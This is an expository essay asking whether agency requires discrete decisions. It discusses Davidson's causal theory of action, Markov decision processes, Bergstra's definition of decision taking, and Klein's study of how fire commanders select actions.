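# Does agency require discrete decisions?

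## What does it mean to say that an agent decides at every step?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* gives a general definition of an agent as a being with the capacity to act, and of agency as the exercise of that capacity. Economists and computer scientists also use the word, applying it to firms, animals and programs as well as people. In their models, an agent commonly chooses one of several possible actions, does it, and then chooses again in a new situation. Much of what people do in a day does not feel like this, so it is an open question whether agency requires a series of separate decisions. The question is hard to answer partly because "decision" has more than one meaning.

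It is difficult to say how many decisions an ordinary episode contains. For example, a woman is buying a house and has to sign the contract at the estate agent's office. She drives rather than taking the train. On the way she stops at a red light, changes lanes, lets a bus out and leaves the main road when she hears a radio report of a jam. She parks, goes in, reads the papers and signs.

The example of the drive to the estate agent comes from Bergstra (2011), *Informatics Perspectives on Decision Taking*, in which the Dutch computer scientist Jan Bergstra develops a theory of decisions. He argues that the number of decisions depends on the theme and the level of detail. If the theme is the ownership of houses, driving through traffic is not part of the decision process, though some of the same acts may count as decisions under another theme. At the extreme, one could treat every act as the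 consequence of an implicit or explicit decision. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in the machine learning paper *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, come close to that extreme. Their traveller to a distant city has to fly or drive, find a taxi, dial each digit of the telephone number and contract the muscles that lift the receiver, and they see "foresight and decision, all the way down to the smallest of actions". People who agree about what the woman did could therefore count anywhere from one decision to many thousands.

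### The causal account of action

One reason to expect a decision behind every act comes from the philosophy of action. Philosophers in this field want to know what separates raising one's arm from the arm merely going up, as it might when somebody tickles a sleeper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, the most widespread answer is that a movement is an intentional action because certain mental states caused it. Donald Davidson gave this view its modern form in 1963. On his account, an action has a "primary reason", a desire paired with a belief about how to satisfy it. The buyer, for example, wants to sign and believes that driving will get her to the office.

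Davidson argued that the reason for an action must also be a cause of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his argument with Larry, who goes to the barber because he wants a haircut. Larry also wants cream soda and believes that the barber sells it. Either desire, together with the relevant belief, would make sense of the visit, but he went for the haircut. Davidson held that only causation can distinguish the reason that explains the visit from the one that merely could have. Later writers added an intention, since a person may want clean teeth and know that dentists clean them, but still not set out until she intends to go. In what David Velleman called the "standard story", desire and belief together cause an intention, and the intention causes the movement.

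The causal account does not by itself imply that a decision lies behind every act. That conclusion needs the further premise that intentions come only from decisions. An intention is a state of being committed to a course of action, and the account requires that this state exist and cause the action, however it arose. Several philosophers hold that people often acquire intentions without any act of forming them.

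Decisions are also hard to count, because philosophers disagree about how to count actions. Suppose the buyer brakes, which stops the car and so holds up a cyclist behind her. For Davidson, this is one action under three descriptions, intentional under the first two and perhaps not under the third. On Alvin Goldman's rival view, holding up the cyclist is a further, unintentional action that the intentional one generates. A rule of one decision per action would therefore give different totals on the two views, even though the buyer's behavior is the same.

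Davidson's examples were mostly brief actions, such as flicking a switch, whereas a drive takes longer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates longer action with someone making an omelette, who plans it, buys milk, melts the butter and breaks the eggs. Some philosophers regard the breaks between these phases as "largely arbitrary" as far as the activity itself is concerned. Others, including Gideon Yaffe and Sarah Paul, object that this view misses real differences between intending and doing. If the first group is right, a long action may have no definite number of steps for the decisions to match.

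The simple causal account also faces a well-known counterexample. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his hand slips. His desire and belief have caused his grip to loosen, yet he has not acted. Harry Frankfurt replied that behaviour is action when the agent guides it as it happens, which shifts attention away from what came before the act. On this view, keeping a car in its lane is as good an example of agency as signing a contract, and perhaps a better one, because the driver guides the car continuously.

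The causal account may also be too demanding for simpler agents. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, observes that philosophers who start from human intentional action find it hard to give a positive account of more elementary forms. Defenders can reply that the causal account is a theory of one important kind of agency, but then it doesn't support a claim about all agents.

### The sequential decision model

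The other source of the idea is decision theory. In the version of the statistician Leonard Savage, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out, a problem has three ingredients. States are features of the world that the agent does not control, such as whether it rains. Outcomes are what the agent cares about. An act assigns an outcome to each state. If P(sᵢ) is the probability that the agent gives to state sᵢ, and u measures how desirable each outcome is to the agent, then the expected utility of an act f is

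U(f) = Σᵢ P(sᵢ) · u(f(sᵢ))

and a rational agent prefers the act for which this sum is largest.

A sequential model strings such problems together in a tree. At each choice point more than one branch is open to the agent, and what happens in between may bring new information. The buyer's journey makes a small example, with invented numbers. The train has a utility of 70 for her. If she takes the car she comes to a junction, where the radio reports whether the main road is clear, and she turns onto the main road or a side road. She thinks it 60 per cent likely that the main road will be clear. The utilities are these:

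| | Main road clear (0.6) | Main road jammed (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the main road | 100 | 20 |
| Take the side road | 60 | 60 |

She works backwards from the junction. There she would take the main road if it is clear, which is worth 100, and the side road if it is not, which is worth 60. Taking the car therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 60 = 84, which is better than the train.

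Now suppose she knows that, out of habit, she never listens to the radio and always follows the main road. The car is then worth only 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68, and she should take the train. The tree has the same two choice points as before, but she expects to act differently at the second. Decision theorists call an agent who reasons this way "sophisticated", and contrast it with a "naïve" agent who assumes that every path through the tree is available. A naïve buyer with the same habit would value the car at 84, take it, and face prospects worth 68.

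Computer scientists use a more regular version, the Markov decision process. As Sutton and colleagues describe it, time runs in discrete steps. At each step the agent perceives a state s and takes an action a, and one step later the environment returns a numerical reward and a new state. A policy π gives the probability π(s, a) of each action in each state. The value of being in a state under that policy is

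V(s) = Σₐ π(s, a) · [ r(s, a) + γ · Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

where r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of arriving in state s′, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The buyer's 84 is what this formula gives for two steps, with γ equal to 1 and all the reward at the end.

A model of this kind is built so that the agent selects something at every step. A driver who carries on has, in the model, selected carrying on. This does not imply that anything in the driver corresponds to the selection. If a modeller describes a forty-minute drive in steps of a tenth of a second, the modelled driver makes 24,000 selections. Halving the step doubles that number without changing anything about the actual driver.

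Sutton and colleagues also define "options", which are courses of action that may last one step or many. An option has a set of states in which it can start, a policy to follow while it lasts, and a probability of ending in each state. An option for opening a door can start only where there is a door, covers reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and ends when the door is open. A primitive action is an option that lasts a single step. With options, the same journey can be one selection, "drive to the office", or several, or 24,000, one for each step.

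The division into steps is sometimes more than a convenience, however. A control program may compute a new output in every cycle, in which case the model's time step matches the program's cycle. Sutton and colleagues also show that an agent can do better than it planned by interrupting an option when a better one becomes available. The points at which an agent would stop and reconsider are facts about the agent, but a modeller has to investigate them separately and can't infer them from the model's time steps.

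John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences between lotteries meet four conditions. The agent must be able to compare any two options, its preferences must not run in circles, and two further conditions govern how it weighs chances. The theorem concerns the pattern of the preferences and does not require the agent to multiply probabilities by utilities when it acts. Some economists treat preference as nothing more than a disposition to choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists take preferences to be judgements that explain choices. Even on that view, a standing judgement that the side road is better in a jam is not an event that recurs every tenth of a second.

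### Three senses of "decision"

Part of the disagreement over the drive disappears once one separates three things that go by the same name.

Decision theorists mostly use "deciding" to mean selecting from a menu. From here on, *choice* will mean selecting and performing one option from a menu that the agent already has. Work on artificial agents also uses "deciding" in this sense. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026), for instance, lists under "deciding" operations such as taking the action with the highest score, drawing an action at random with probabilities based on the scores, and holding a majority vote among evaluators.

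Philosophers of action usually mean by "decision" a *mental decision*, the momentary act of forming an intention, which ends uncertainty about what to do. Michael Bratman's work on planning explains why such an act is useful. A person who finds Daytona Beach and Poughkeepsie equally attractive for a holiday could go on comparing them indefinitely. Once she intends to go to Daytona Beach, she can stop comparing them and book a hotel. She may make the mental decision months before the journey, whereas a choice in the sense just given includes performing the action.

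The remaining sense of "decision" is official. *Decision Taking versus Action Determination* (Bergstra 2012) defines *decision taking* as what an agent in a recognised role does when it produces a lasting piece of information and expects it to lead others, or itself, to act. In Bergstra's example, someone signs a contract to buy a car, and the contract is the *decision outcome*. He admits that the definition is exotic, and decisions are rare under it. It also excludes the mental sense: *Decision Taking as a Service* (2012) does not count making up one's mind in preparation for an action as decision taking.

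There are now three different counts of the decisions in the example of the drive to the estate agent. Under the official sense, the signature is the only decision. It counts even if the buyer had nothing left to select by then, because Bergstra allows decisions whose only alternative was not deciding at that time.

Mental decisions are harder to count. She may have made one at the junction, if the news of the jam left her unsure for a moment. She probably made none at the red light. She made the most important one, to buy the house, weeks earlier, so it falls outside the episode.

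Choices are the hardest to count, because the number depends on who lists the options. When a light has just turned red, Bergstra writes, a driver has to determine whether to stop or go on; if she stops, whether gently or abruptly, and whether short of the white line or a little over it; and if she goes on, whether faster, slower or at the same speed. A modeller can list these options, but the driver had no such list in front of her. She found what to do and did it at once, which Bergstra calls *action determination*. If the list has to be hers, the drive contains only a handful of choices, including taking the car rather than the train, but it contains as many as the modeller likes if the modeller may supply the list.

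"An agent decides at every step" is therefore true by stipulation when it describes the selections in a sequential model. It is false as a claim about official acts, because people don't perform one, such as signing a document, at every step. It is a substantial claim about how agents work only when it refers to mental decisions or to choices from the agent's own menu, and then it needs evidence that neither the causal account nor the formula for expected utility provides.

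### Open for the agent and open for the observer

The word "open" is similarly ambiguous. Behaviour is *open for the agent* when the agent has not yet settled what it will do, and *open for an observer* when the observer cannot yet tell what the agent will do. Suppose the buyer is still a mile from the junction and has not thought about which road to take. Her husband knows that she always turns off at the first report of a jam, and he has just heard such a report. Her behaviour is open for her but not for him. If she had instead planned at breakfast to take the side road and told nobody, her behaviour would be open for him but not for her.

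Bergstra uses separate terms for the two standpoints. "Action determination" is something the acting agent does, while "choice determination" refers to the factors that may let an outsider predict what the agent will select. He concedes that the terms are unfortunately similar.

An agent can also predict its own choices as an observer would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of Ulysses, who has to sail past the sirens and can have his crew tie him to the mast. If he sails unbound, he will later have to choose between staying with the sirens and going home to Ithaca. The decision tree includes both options, but before setting out he gives staying a probability of 1 and going home a probability of 0. He chooses to be tied to the mast because of this prediction.

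Confusing the two senses makes decisions seem more common than the evidence warrants. A passenger surprised by the turn at the junction may assume that the driver decided on it just then. This is a *postulated decision*, one that an observer assumes without evidence. The assumption rests on the passenger's surprise, which is a fact about the passenger rather than the driver. On the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, one may ascribe mental states wherever doing so leads to successful predictions. This may seem to justify the passenger's assumption, but most defenders of the causal account also require that the agent really have those internal states. Even a successful prediction from the driver's beliefs and desires would not show when she settled the matter, or whether she did so in a separate act at all.

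Probabilities in a model don't show this difference either. If a policy gives the driver a 0.4 probability of leaving the main road, that number could represent her own indecision or a passenger's uncertainty about a route she chose at breakfast.

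## When does an act count as a decision rather than a choice?

The official sense of "decision" is the least familiar of the three. Bergstra set it out in 2011 and revised it in 2014, under the name "outcome oriented decision taking". He offers a "constructing" definition, a kind common in computer science, where an automaton, for example, is defined as a list of parts of specified types. Such a definition doesn't describe how people already use a word or prescribe how they should behave. He asks readers to set aside their earlier intuitions, and he expects that some events they had thought of as decisions will no longer count, while others will start to.

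### The act, its outcome and its effect

The word "decision" can mean the act of deciding, which may take a board an hour, or the result, which may be recorded in the minutes. Bergstra uses it for the act, just as "collision" means an event of colliding, whereas "inscription" means what remains after somebody has inscribed something. His reason is partly practical. If "decision" meant the result, English would have no obvious name for the act, while the result can be called a "decision outcome". The act also belongs to an agent, a time and a place and is soon over, while the outcome lasts and is often the best evidence that the act took place. He concedes that the convention can't hold everywhere, since a "design decision" is normally a result.

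A decision's effect is separate from the decision and its outcome, and arises when somebody carries the outcome out. If nobody does, the decision has an outcome but no effect. A decision therefore need not be decisive. Whether an act was decisive depends on what followed, so this can be judged only afterwards. Even a decision by an American president may be one step in a political process that it does not control.

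Bergstra divides decision making into decision preparation followed by decision taking. Preparation covers whatever influences the content of the outcome, such as collecting reports, comparing proposals and drafting. Taking the decision may then just mean giving a finished draft its official status. Reserving a meeting room and ordering lunch belong only to a wider "decision process", because they make the meeting possible without influencing its result. Bergstra does not require deliberation between options.

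This raises a problem about when a decision occurs. If somebody plans on Monday to sign on Friday, she seems to have already decided on Monday. In *Decision Taking for Selling Thread Startup*, a case study of how owners sell houses and other valuable goods, Bergstra (2012) answers that the agent can break off the plan at several points, so the decision may never happen. He grants that once the last of these points has passed, a decision can be unavoidable before anyone has taken it. His definition therefore dates the decision but not the moment when the matter was settled, which can be earlier.

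### One purchase, part by part

Bergstra gives the example of a car contract but does not apply each part of his definition to it. Suppose Anna buys a used car from a dealer. The parts of the definition apply to her as follows, with invented details.

| Part | What it specifies | Anna's purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Time and place | When and where the act occurs, possibly over an interval | Friday, 4.00 to 4.15 p.m., at the dealer's desk |
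| Timing | What constrains the time, such as a deadline or a period of opportunity | The dealer will hold the car until Saturday |
| Decider | The agent, which may be a group | Anna |
| Role | The capacity in which the decider acts, from which its powers follow | A buyer with the legal capacity to make a contract |
| Input data | Options, preferences, reports, advice and drafts | An inspection report, two rival offers and the dealer's draft |
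| Outcome | A lasting text or other meaningful code | The signed contract |
| Outcome type | The class of outcome, such as a reply, an assertion or a plan | A plan for payment and delivery on Monday |
| Novelty | How much of the content was open beforehand | Only the price of new tyres |
| Protocol | The steps that should lead up to the act | Check the papers, the mileage and the seller's identity |
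| Scopes | The groups of agents whom the decision concerns | Five groups, described below |
| Public expectation and intention | What the decider tells others that she expects and wants | The exchange will go ahead, and she wants a car for work |
| Private expectation and intention | What she shares only with those who decide with her | The car will last two years, after which she means to move to the city |
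| Risk analysis (optional) | How the outcome might fail to bring what she intends | The dealer might go bankrupt before Monday |

The endorsement scope contains those Anna decides for, here herself and her partner, who is paying half. The primary announcement scope contains those she addresses the outcome to, here the dealer. The implementation scope contains those who will carry out the decision, such as the mechanic who fits the tyres and the bank that transfers the money. The secondary announcement scope contains others who may hear of the outcome, such as her insurer. The effect scope contains those whose lives the purchase should change, including the children she will drive to school.

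Anna can start preparing before she has a particular car in mind. In his study of selling, Bergstra imagines a buyer who narrows the search to automatic four-wheel drives made after 2002 and driven at most 200,000 kilometres. He calls this preparation "well in advance". "Just in time" preparation, such as printing the contract, starts only once the buyer knows when she will sign.

The definition depends largely on the decider's role and expectations. *Decision Taking as a Service* treats a text from somebody with no known role as a mere speech act. A passer-by who signed Anna's contract for fun would leave the same kind of mark on the paper, but would have no standing to make the dealer deliver. The decider also needs some grounds for expecting the outcome to lead to what she intends. If Anna signed believing that the dealer never honoured his contracts, she would not meet this condition.

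Two features of the purchase fit Bergstra's account of decisions less neatly. A contract normally needs two signatures, so it is the outcome of a joint decision. Bergstra acknowledges that his earlier papers did not analyse joint decisions, though he thinks it is straightforward to extend the account to them. Anna also has to carry out part of the contract herself, which makes it resemble a promise. According to *Promises, Impositions, and other Directionals* (2014), people usually expect a promiser to keep the promise in person, but they have no such expectation of a decider. For example, when a government decides to go to war, its military staff put the decision into effect.

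On that test, Anna's undertaking to pay looks like a promise, and the dealer's duty to deliver looks like the effect of a decision. Bergstra (2013), in *Decision Taking versus Promise Issuing*, uses the term "promissory decision" for a case in which only the decider has to act. On his account, it differs from a promise because the decider's role can make it binding. Readers who think promises also bind will find this difference slight, and Bergstra himself describes the boundary as gradual.

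### Choices, votes and actions found on the spot

Bergstra thinks the list of parts fits too many events, so he adds that a decision can't be a choice from a menu, a vote or an instance of action determination.

Suppose Anna takes a cheese sandwich from the four kinds on a café counter. She chose from a menu but produced no description of her selection before taking it. If she had written the item down instead of taking it, she would have made a plan, in Bergstra's terms. *Decision Taking as a Service* gives two examples closer to the boundary between choice and decision. A car owner signs a form instructing a dealer to install a telephone kit, and the form can count as a decision outcome. Another driver, buying food, fuel and a newspaper, adds a map for her car because she likes the look of it, perhaps without carrying out any decision.

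However, the first exclusion seems to conflict with the definition itself. It rules out any outcome that is a selection from a predetermined menu. If the dealer had laid out contracts for three cars and Anna had signed one, her contract would be excluded. Yet the definition lists yes-or-no replies among the types of outcome, and under novelty it includes an outcome that indicates one answer from a given list. *Decision Taking as a Service* takes a weaker position, on which choices and decisions overlap, neither class contains the other, and most decisions are not choices.

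An example about appointments suggests how to reconcile these statements. A committee picks one of the available candidates, and a higher body appoints that person on the committee's advice. In Bergstra's view, the committee has chosen and the higher body has decided without choosing again. A choice can therefore be an input to a decision. By the same reasoning, Anna chooses among the three cars, perhaps only a second before she signs, and her signature is the decision. This reading is easier to defend, but it makes the first exclusion almost redundant. Choosing the sandwich would not count as a decision even without a separate rule against choices, because it produces no decision outcome.

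Voting falls under the second exclusion because casting a vote is a way of choosing. A voter in a secret national ballot can't predict what her own vote will do, and nobody can trace it to her, so the vote lacks the expected impact that a decision outcome should have. But *Decision Taking as a Service* allows exceptions here too. An open vote on a small board may count as a group decision if the members act in clear roles, can reasonably predict the impact of their votes, and know what will probably follow from the result, and if publishing the result sets others to work. Large groups are a harder case because Bergstra doubts that they have intentions.

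The third exclusion, action determination, covers more than a driver's small adjustments. An owner who answers a bid with a spoken "yes" may sell a valuable item, if the market's conventions allow it. According to Bergstra, the owner has then sold it without taking a decision to sell. If the market required a written contract, selling the same item at the same price would involve a decision. Bergstra accepts this result. On his theory, whether somebody has decided depends partly on the institutions around them, so studying the seller's thoughts alone could not settle it.

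### Decisionness and postulated decisions

Many cases fall between the spoken "yes" and the signed contract, such as an email to the dealer agreeing to the price. Bergstra doubts that there is a sharp line and suggests reading the definition as an outline of a scale, which he calls "decisionness" or the "degree of decisionality". An event with all the attributes scores 1, and an outcome with no other attribute scores 0. Anna's signature would score close to 1. The email would score lower because, although it is a lasting text from a buyer with clear expectations, it may follow no protocol. Bergstra gives no rule for weighing one missing attribute against another, so scores between 0 and 1 can't be calculated. He also expects different groups to disagree about the same event.

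An act's score does not depend on whether anyone calls it a decision. A priest who declares a couple married acts in a recognised role and issues a certificate, and Bergstra counts this as a decision. He suggests that people hesitate to call it one because the priest seems to have had no choice, but the priest could have declined.

An observer can in principle assess decisionness during the event, but decisiveness only in hindsight. This bears on postulated decisions, which Bergstra rejects. Suppose that everyone leaves a building and an observer speaks of "the emergency evacuation decision". The phrase refers to something if a manager issued a written order, but if a bell rang and people walked out, there may have been no such decision. Bergstra compares the phrase to "the top of a stack", a computing term for the item most recently added to a pile of data. If the stack is empty, the term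 refers to nothing. The observer may even complain that nobody took the evacuation decision properly, when the problem is that nobody took a decision and someone should have.

Bergstra notes that several very serious violations of human rights in the twentieth century do not seem to have followed a well-organised process of decision making. An investigator who assumes there was a decision may spend years looking for an order that never existed. Bergstra makes one exception to his rule. If an organisation can carry out an activity only after a decision, one may speak of "the decision" to carry it out. A payment from an account that requires a signed authorisation would be an example. The inference that someone made a decision is then only as good as the evidence that people followed the procedure.

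He is less strict about what comes before a decision. He says every decision ends a "phase of indecision", in which at least the decider is aware that a decision is due. He allows us to postulate this phase without any record of it, yet he forbids much the same inference from an act to an unseen decision. His theory would lose little if he dropped the requirement that a phase of indecision come first.

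### Scarcity and the case of animals

Bergstra infers from this definition that decisions are relatively scarce among the processes that settle future behaviour, and that choices, changes of preference, plan formation and action determination are all more common. Agents who act in real time seldom have time to produce a decision outcome first, and he doubts, for separate reasons, that most software takes decisions. *Personal Multi-threading* (2014) applies the theory to a person who switches between tasks. A switch results from decision taking only if a protocol has produced a decision outcome and carrying out that outcome has caused the switch. This is implausible for one person working alone, and the paper names choice as the most plausible cause.

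Bergstra also lists everyday choices that he does not regard as decisions, such as when to walk the dog, when to stop filling a cup of coffee and which telecom provider to use. The last is surprising because taking out a telephone subscription often involves a contract, which is what made Anna's purchase a decision. He may have been thinking only of selecting a provider.

Bergstra argues that animals take no decisions because a decision requires an outcome, an outcome is storable and meaningful information, and animals cannot produce such information. Most animals can still make choices. The premise that animals cannot produce such information is weak. A wolf's scent mark lasts for some time and affects what other wolves do, so durability alone does not exclude it. Bergstra's 2012 version is better because it sets a stricter requirement. He finds it implausible that an animal produces a piece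 of information that encodes its intentions and expectations. Whether a wolf expects anything of its mark is an empirical question that a definition cannot answer.

He writes that the conclusion about animals might be "mistaken on biological grounds", or might be a reason to rework the definition. He also accepts that a person acting alone, without the support of technology in a broad sense that includes social organisation, can hardly take decisions either. For example, a castaway who resolves to build a raft has no office to act from and nobody to read the order.

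### Objections to the definition

The main objection is that decisions are scarce largely by stipulation. If a decision needs a role, an outcome and an explicit expectation, the definition alone rules out stopping at a red light. How often acts meet the definition is an empirical question, on which Bergstra offers examples rather than counts, and the answer varies. A notary may witness several decisions in a morning. In 2012 the University of Amsterdam was preparing for accreditation, which, Bergstra reports, required it to increase the amount of decision taking at many levels. *Decision Taking as a Service* also describes how an organisation can become "decision-low", for instance by passing its decisions to an outside body or replacing them with choices.

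Bergstra's exclusion of choice from decision also conflicts with established usage. Herbert Simon, whose work shaped the study of organisations, divided decision making into intelligence (finding and defining the problem), design, choice and implementation. *ABI Approach* (2024), which deals with bias in decisions under risk, uses this model and locates the decision in the choice phase. Bergstra instead places choice in the preparation for a decision and implementation outside decision making. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* differs even more from Bergstra, since it classifies an artificial agent's refusal of a question outside its competence as "deciding".

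Bergstra replies that much of the literature on decision making is really about making a choice, and that "decision theory" can keep its name as long as everyone understands that choice is its subject. He applies the same distinction to computer science, where researchers call the halting problem (determining whether a given program will ever stop) "undecidable". He would rather call it "not effectively solvable", because a method that merely sorts programs into two groups, with no intended effect, would be making choices. This makes his vocabulary consistent, but it gives a decision theorist no reason to adopt it. It also means that the two theories barely compete, since a result about how people should select among uncertain options neither supports nor refutes a claim about how often they make decisions in Bergstra's sense, such as by signing a document.

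The circularity is a more serious difficulty, because it arises inside the theory. An act can be an agent's decision only if it belongs to the class of decisions that the agent has the power to take, but nobody can say what belongs to that class without already knowing what a decision is. Bergstra compares the notions of "country" and "inhabitant", which have to be defined together. The class also changes as the agent acts. Somebody who spends nearly all their cash on a building can then take fewer decisions that cost money. Bergstra sees no way to remove the circle, so his definition ignores it and places no constraint on who may be a decider.

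How much this circularity matters depends on the case. Contract law, which doesn't use Bergstra's concept, determines who can buy a car, so it removes the circularity in Anna's case. A company's rules can do the same for its directors. A group of friends planning a holiday may have no such rules, and then the theory provides no independent test of who has the power to decide.

Bergstra broadened the theory in 2013 by adding an "internalized" kind of decision, whose outcome stays in the decider's mind. If these count, decisions may be much more common, and the castaway may be able to take one after all. He keeps the external kind as the default because reports of internalized decisions can hardly be read as records of observable facts.

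Bergstra also has doubts about his own theory. He cites some research on elementary mathematics, which concluded that people who deal flexibly with inconsistent ideas of a concept perform better than people who artificially apply refined and consistent ones. If the same is true of decisions, learning his theory could make somebody worse at making them. He wants this investigated before anyone advertises the theory as a practical tool.

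### What the distinction is still good for

One can reject this use of the word "decision" and still keep the distinction. Lasting outcomes produced by people in known roles have uses that selecting from a menu lacks. Bergstra gives several reasons for an organisation to make its important actions follow from decisions, including that outsiders can more easily see how and why it acted, auditors can check whether it used only permissible arguments, and members of a group can share responsibility. *Decision Taking as a Service* adds that an organisation that wants to be less accountable can turn its decisions into mere choices. The options and selections might be the same in both organisations, so a theory based only on choice would miss the difference.

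The distinction also helps to show where something went wrong. Suppose Anna still has no working car the following Wednesday. The inspection may have missed a fault, which is a failure of preparation. The man who signed for the dealer may have had no authority to do so, which is a failure in taking the decision. Or the contract may have been sound but the dealer didn't deliver, which is a failure in carrying out what was decided. People may call all three "a bad decision", although they need different remedies.

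Finally, observers can look for evidence of a decision in this sense. If a procedure requires a signed order and a careful search finds none, that is evidence that nobody made the decision. Someone watching Anna take the sandwich at the café counter has no comparable test, because she could have made a mental decision a minute earlier, acted out of habit, or reached for the nearest plate.

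## What settles the next action when no decision is taken?

In Bergstra's theory, choice and action determination are two ways for an agent to settle its own open behaviour without taking a decision. Anna made a choice when she took her cheese sandwich from a counter that held four kinds. If she had arrived hungry in a strange kitchen, opened cupboards and eaten the first thing that appealed to her, that would have been action determination.

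A choice takes time, even though it leaves no record. As Bergstra describes it, the agent generates a menu, goes through whatever steps it needs to find out which item it will take, and then performs that item. The choice is not complete until the agent performs the item. While Anna's hand is still in her pocket, she has not chosen cheese, however sure she feels, and if another customer takes the last one, she has to start again. Similarly, on Bergstra's account, somebody who has made several plans still has to choose among them before she can start on one.

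Bergstra draws the line between choice and action determination differently in different papers. The definition above, on which action determination involves no ready-made menu of options, comes from his 2011 paper. In 2012, he also used the term for picking an option from a menu and acting on it at once. In 2013, he treated "real time choice" as a special case of action determination, in which no earlier decision has fixed how the agent will choose. The 2011 definition is more useful here because it distinguishes between choosing badly from good options and failing to think of a good option at all. The boundary is still not sharp, since someone who opens a fridge and looks along the shelves creates a menu for herself by looking.

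### A red light and an empty shop

Bergstra's main example of action determination is the driver at a light that has just turned red, who may stop gently, stop abruptly or go on. She can't study these options at leisure, because both ways of stopping soon become impossible. As an invented example, suppose she is 50 metres from the line, travelling at 50 kilometres an hour (about 14 metres a second), and needs one second to get her foot onto the brake. A gentle stop, slowing by 3 metres per second every second, takes 46 metres including the distance covered in that first second, so it becomes impossible after about 0.3 seconds. An abrupt stop at twice that rate takes 30 metres and becomes impossible after about 1.4 seconds. If she spent three seconds recording the words "I will stop gently before the line", she would then be 8 metres from the line and unable to stop before it.

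This is Bergstra's reason for thinking that real-time demands often rule out a recorded outcome. He adds that decision taking is too slow to make good use of what a sensor shows at this instant, and too fast to collect many readings and analyse them statistically. Sensor data is more plausibly used during preparation. A council deciding how long the amber light should last can use a month of traffic counts, whereas the driver has only what she can see. Bergstra allows one exception, in which a protocol uses live social media data to block a decision when many opponents are online.

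A decision took place only if its record brings about the action. If a car would have braked just the same without an entry in its log, the entry is not a decision outcome in Bergstra's sense. Speed alone does not settle the matter, since a computer can write a log entry in far less time than a car needs to brake.

In his other example, a customer who is in no hurry enters a shop and nobody serves him. He has to determine whether to wait or leave. If he waits, he has to determine this again, until somebody serves him or he concludes that the waiting must end. He has time to write "I will wait" on a piece of paper, but he doesn't, because nobody, including him, needs the note for him to keep waiting. Time pressure therefore explains the missing outcome at the traffic light but not in the shop.

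The word "again" also does not fit every case of waiting. Three customers might each wait five minutes and then leave. The first checks his watch every thirty seconds and asks himself whether to stay. The second reads the news on his phone and does not think about leaving until he reaches the end of an article. The third told himself at the door that he would wait five minutes. Bergstra's description fits only the first. The second stays because nothing interrupts him, and the third is following an earlier intention. Saying that all three repeatedly determine whether to stay would bring back, under a new name, the assumption that an agent selects something at every step.

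### How fire commanders find a course of action

Bergstra notes that other researchers use the term "natural decision making" when people select actions in real time, and he cites the American psychologist Gary Klein, who began studying firefighters in the 1980s. *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025), from ShadowBox Training, a company that teaches these skills, recounts that the first fire chief Klein interviewed began by saying, "I don't make decisions." The chief said he just followed protocol, but when Klein asked to see it, he admitted that it wasn't written down.

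The full study, *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988), drew on interviews with 26 officers, who had an average of 23 years' experience, about 32 difficult incidents, nearly all of them fires. Each officer first told the whole story without interruption. The interviewers then built a timeline and went back over it, asking what the officer had noticed, what else he could have done and why he had acted as he did. The interviews produced 156 "decision points", moments when somebody could have taken a different course. The officers estimated that they had dealt with 78 per cent of these in under a minute.

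One fire, at an oil pumping station, lasted almost a week and was unlike anything the local crews had seen, so the researchers also counted it separately.

| How the officer settled what to do | Other incidents | Pumping station | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised a familiar kind of situation | 117 | 10 | 127 (81%) |
| Compared options | 10 | 8 | 18 (12%) |
| Constructed a new option | 7 | 4 | 11 (7%) |

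Klein and his colleagues called the most common pattern *recognition-primed decision*. An experienced officer recognizes a fire as one of a familiar kind, so he knows which signs to watch for, what to expect and the usual response. If there is time, he imagines carrying out that response. If it works in his imagination, he goes ahead. Otherwise, he alters it or turns to the next one that occurs to him.

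During a rescue from a highway overpass, a fire commander considered his options one at a time. A woman was hanging face down from the supports of a road sign, with two firefighters holding on to her. The commander first thought of the standard harness, but it fastens from the front, and turning her over would have been dangerous. He then thought of a strap, but it had the same fault. He tried to imagine another way of using the strap, but gave up because it was too complicated to explain to his crew. Then he remembered the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fastens from behind, and he ordered it. All this took less than a minute. The belt was too large and she slipped out of it, but a crew on a ladder below caught her. He realised only afterwards that he could simply have tied a rope to her wrists.

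The rope just didn't occur to him. He never compared two options, and he never had a set of options that left out the rope. This is close to action determination in the narrow sense.

Recognition also includes noticing that something does not fit. In another incident, an officer led his men into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the center of the fire. The water had little effect, and the house was very hot and strangely quiet. He did not know what was happening, but he ordered everyone out. Within a minute after they left, the floor collapsed because the fire had been in the basement. He credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues suggest that he reacted to a mismatch between the heat, the quiet and the water's small effect.

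The figure of 81 per cent covers only the 156 points at which the researchers could find two options, not everything the officers did. The officers rarely saw themselves as choosing between alternatives, and usually they could not name any when asked. The interviewers then asked what a foolish novice might have done, and sometimes proposed the alternatives themselves. The officers were also relying on memory, in four cases of events more than five years old, and the researchers did not formally check whether different people would code the same interview in the same way. However, the interviewers looked first for signs that an officer had weighed options, and they considered other explanations only when they found none, which counts in favour of the result.

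ShadowBox Training gives the result as 117 out of 134, leaving out the pumping station, and adds that most of the exceptions came from that one fire. In the original counts, only 12 of the 29 did. Still, officers compared options more often in the unfamiliar fire, at 8 of its 22 points and only 10 of the 134 others. Much of the deliberation at the pumping station took place in groups, so unfamiliarity may not fully explain the difference.

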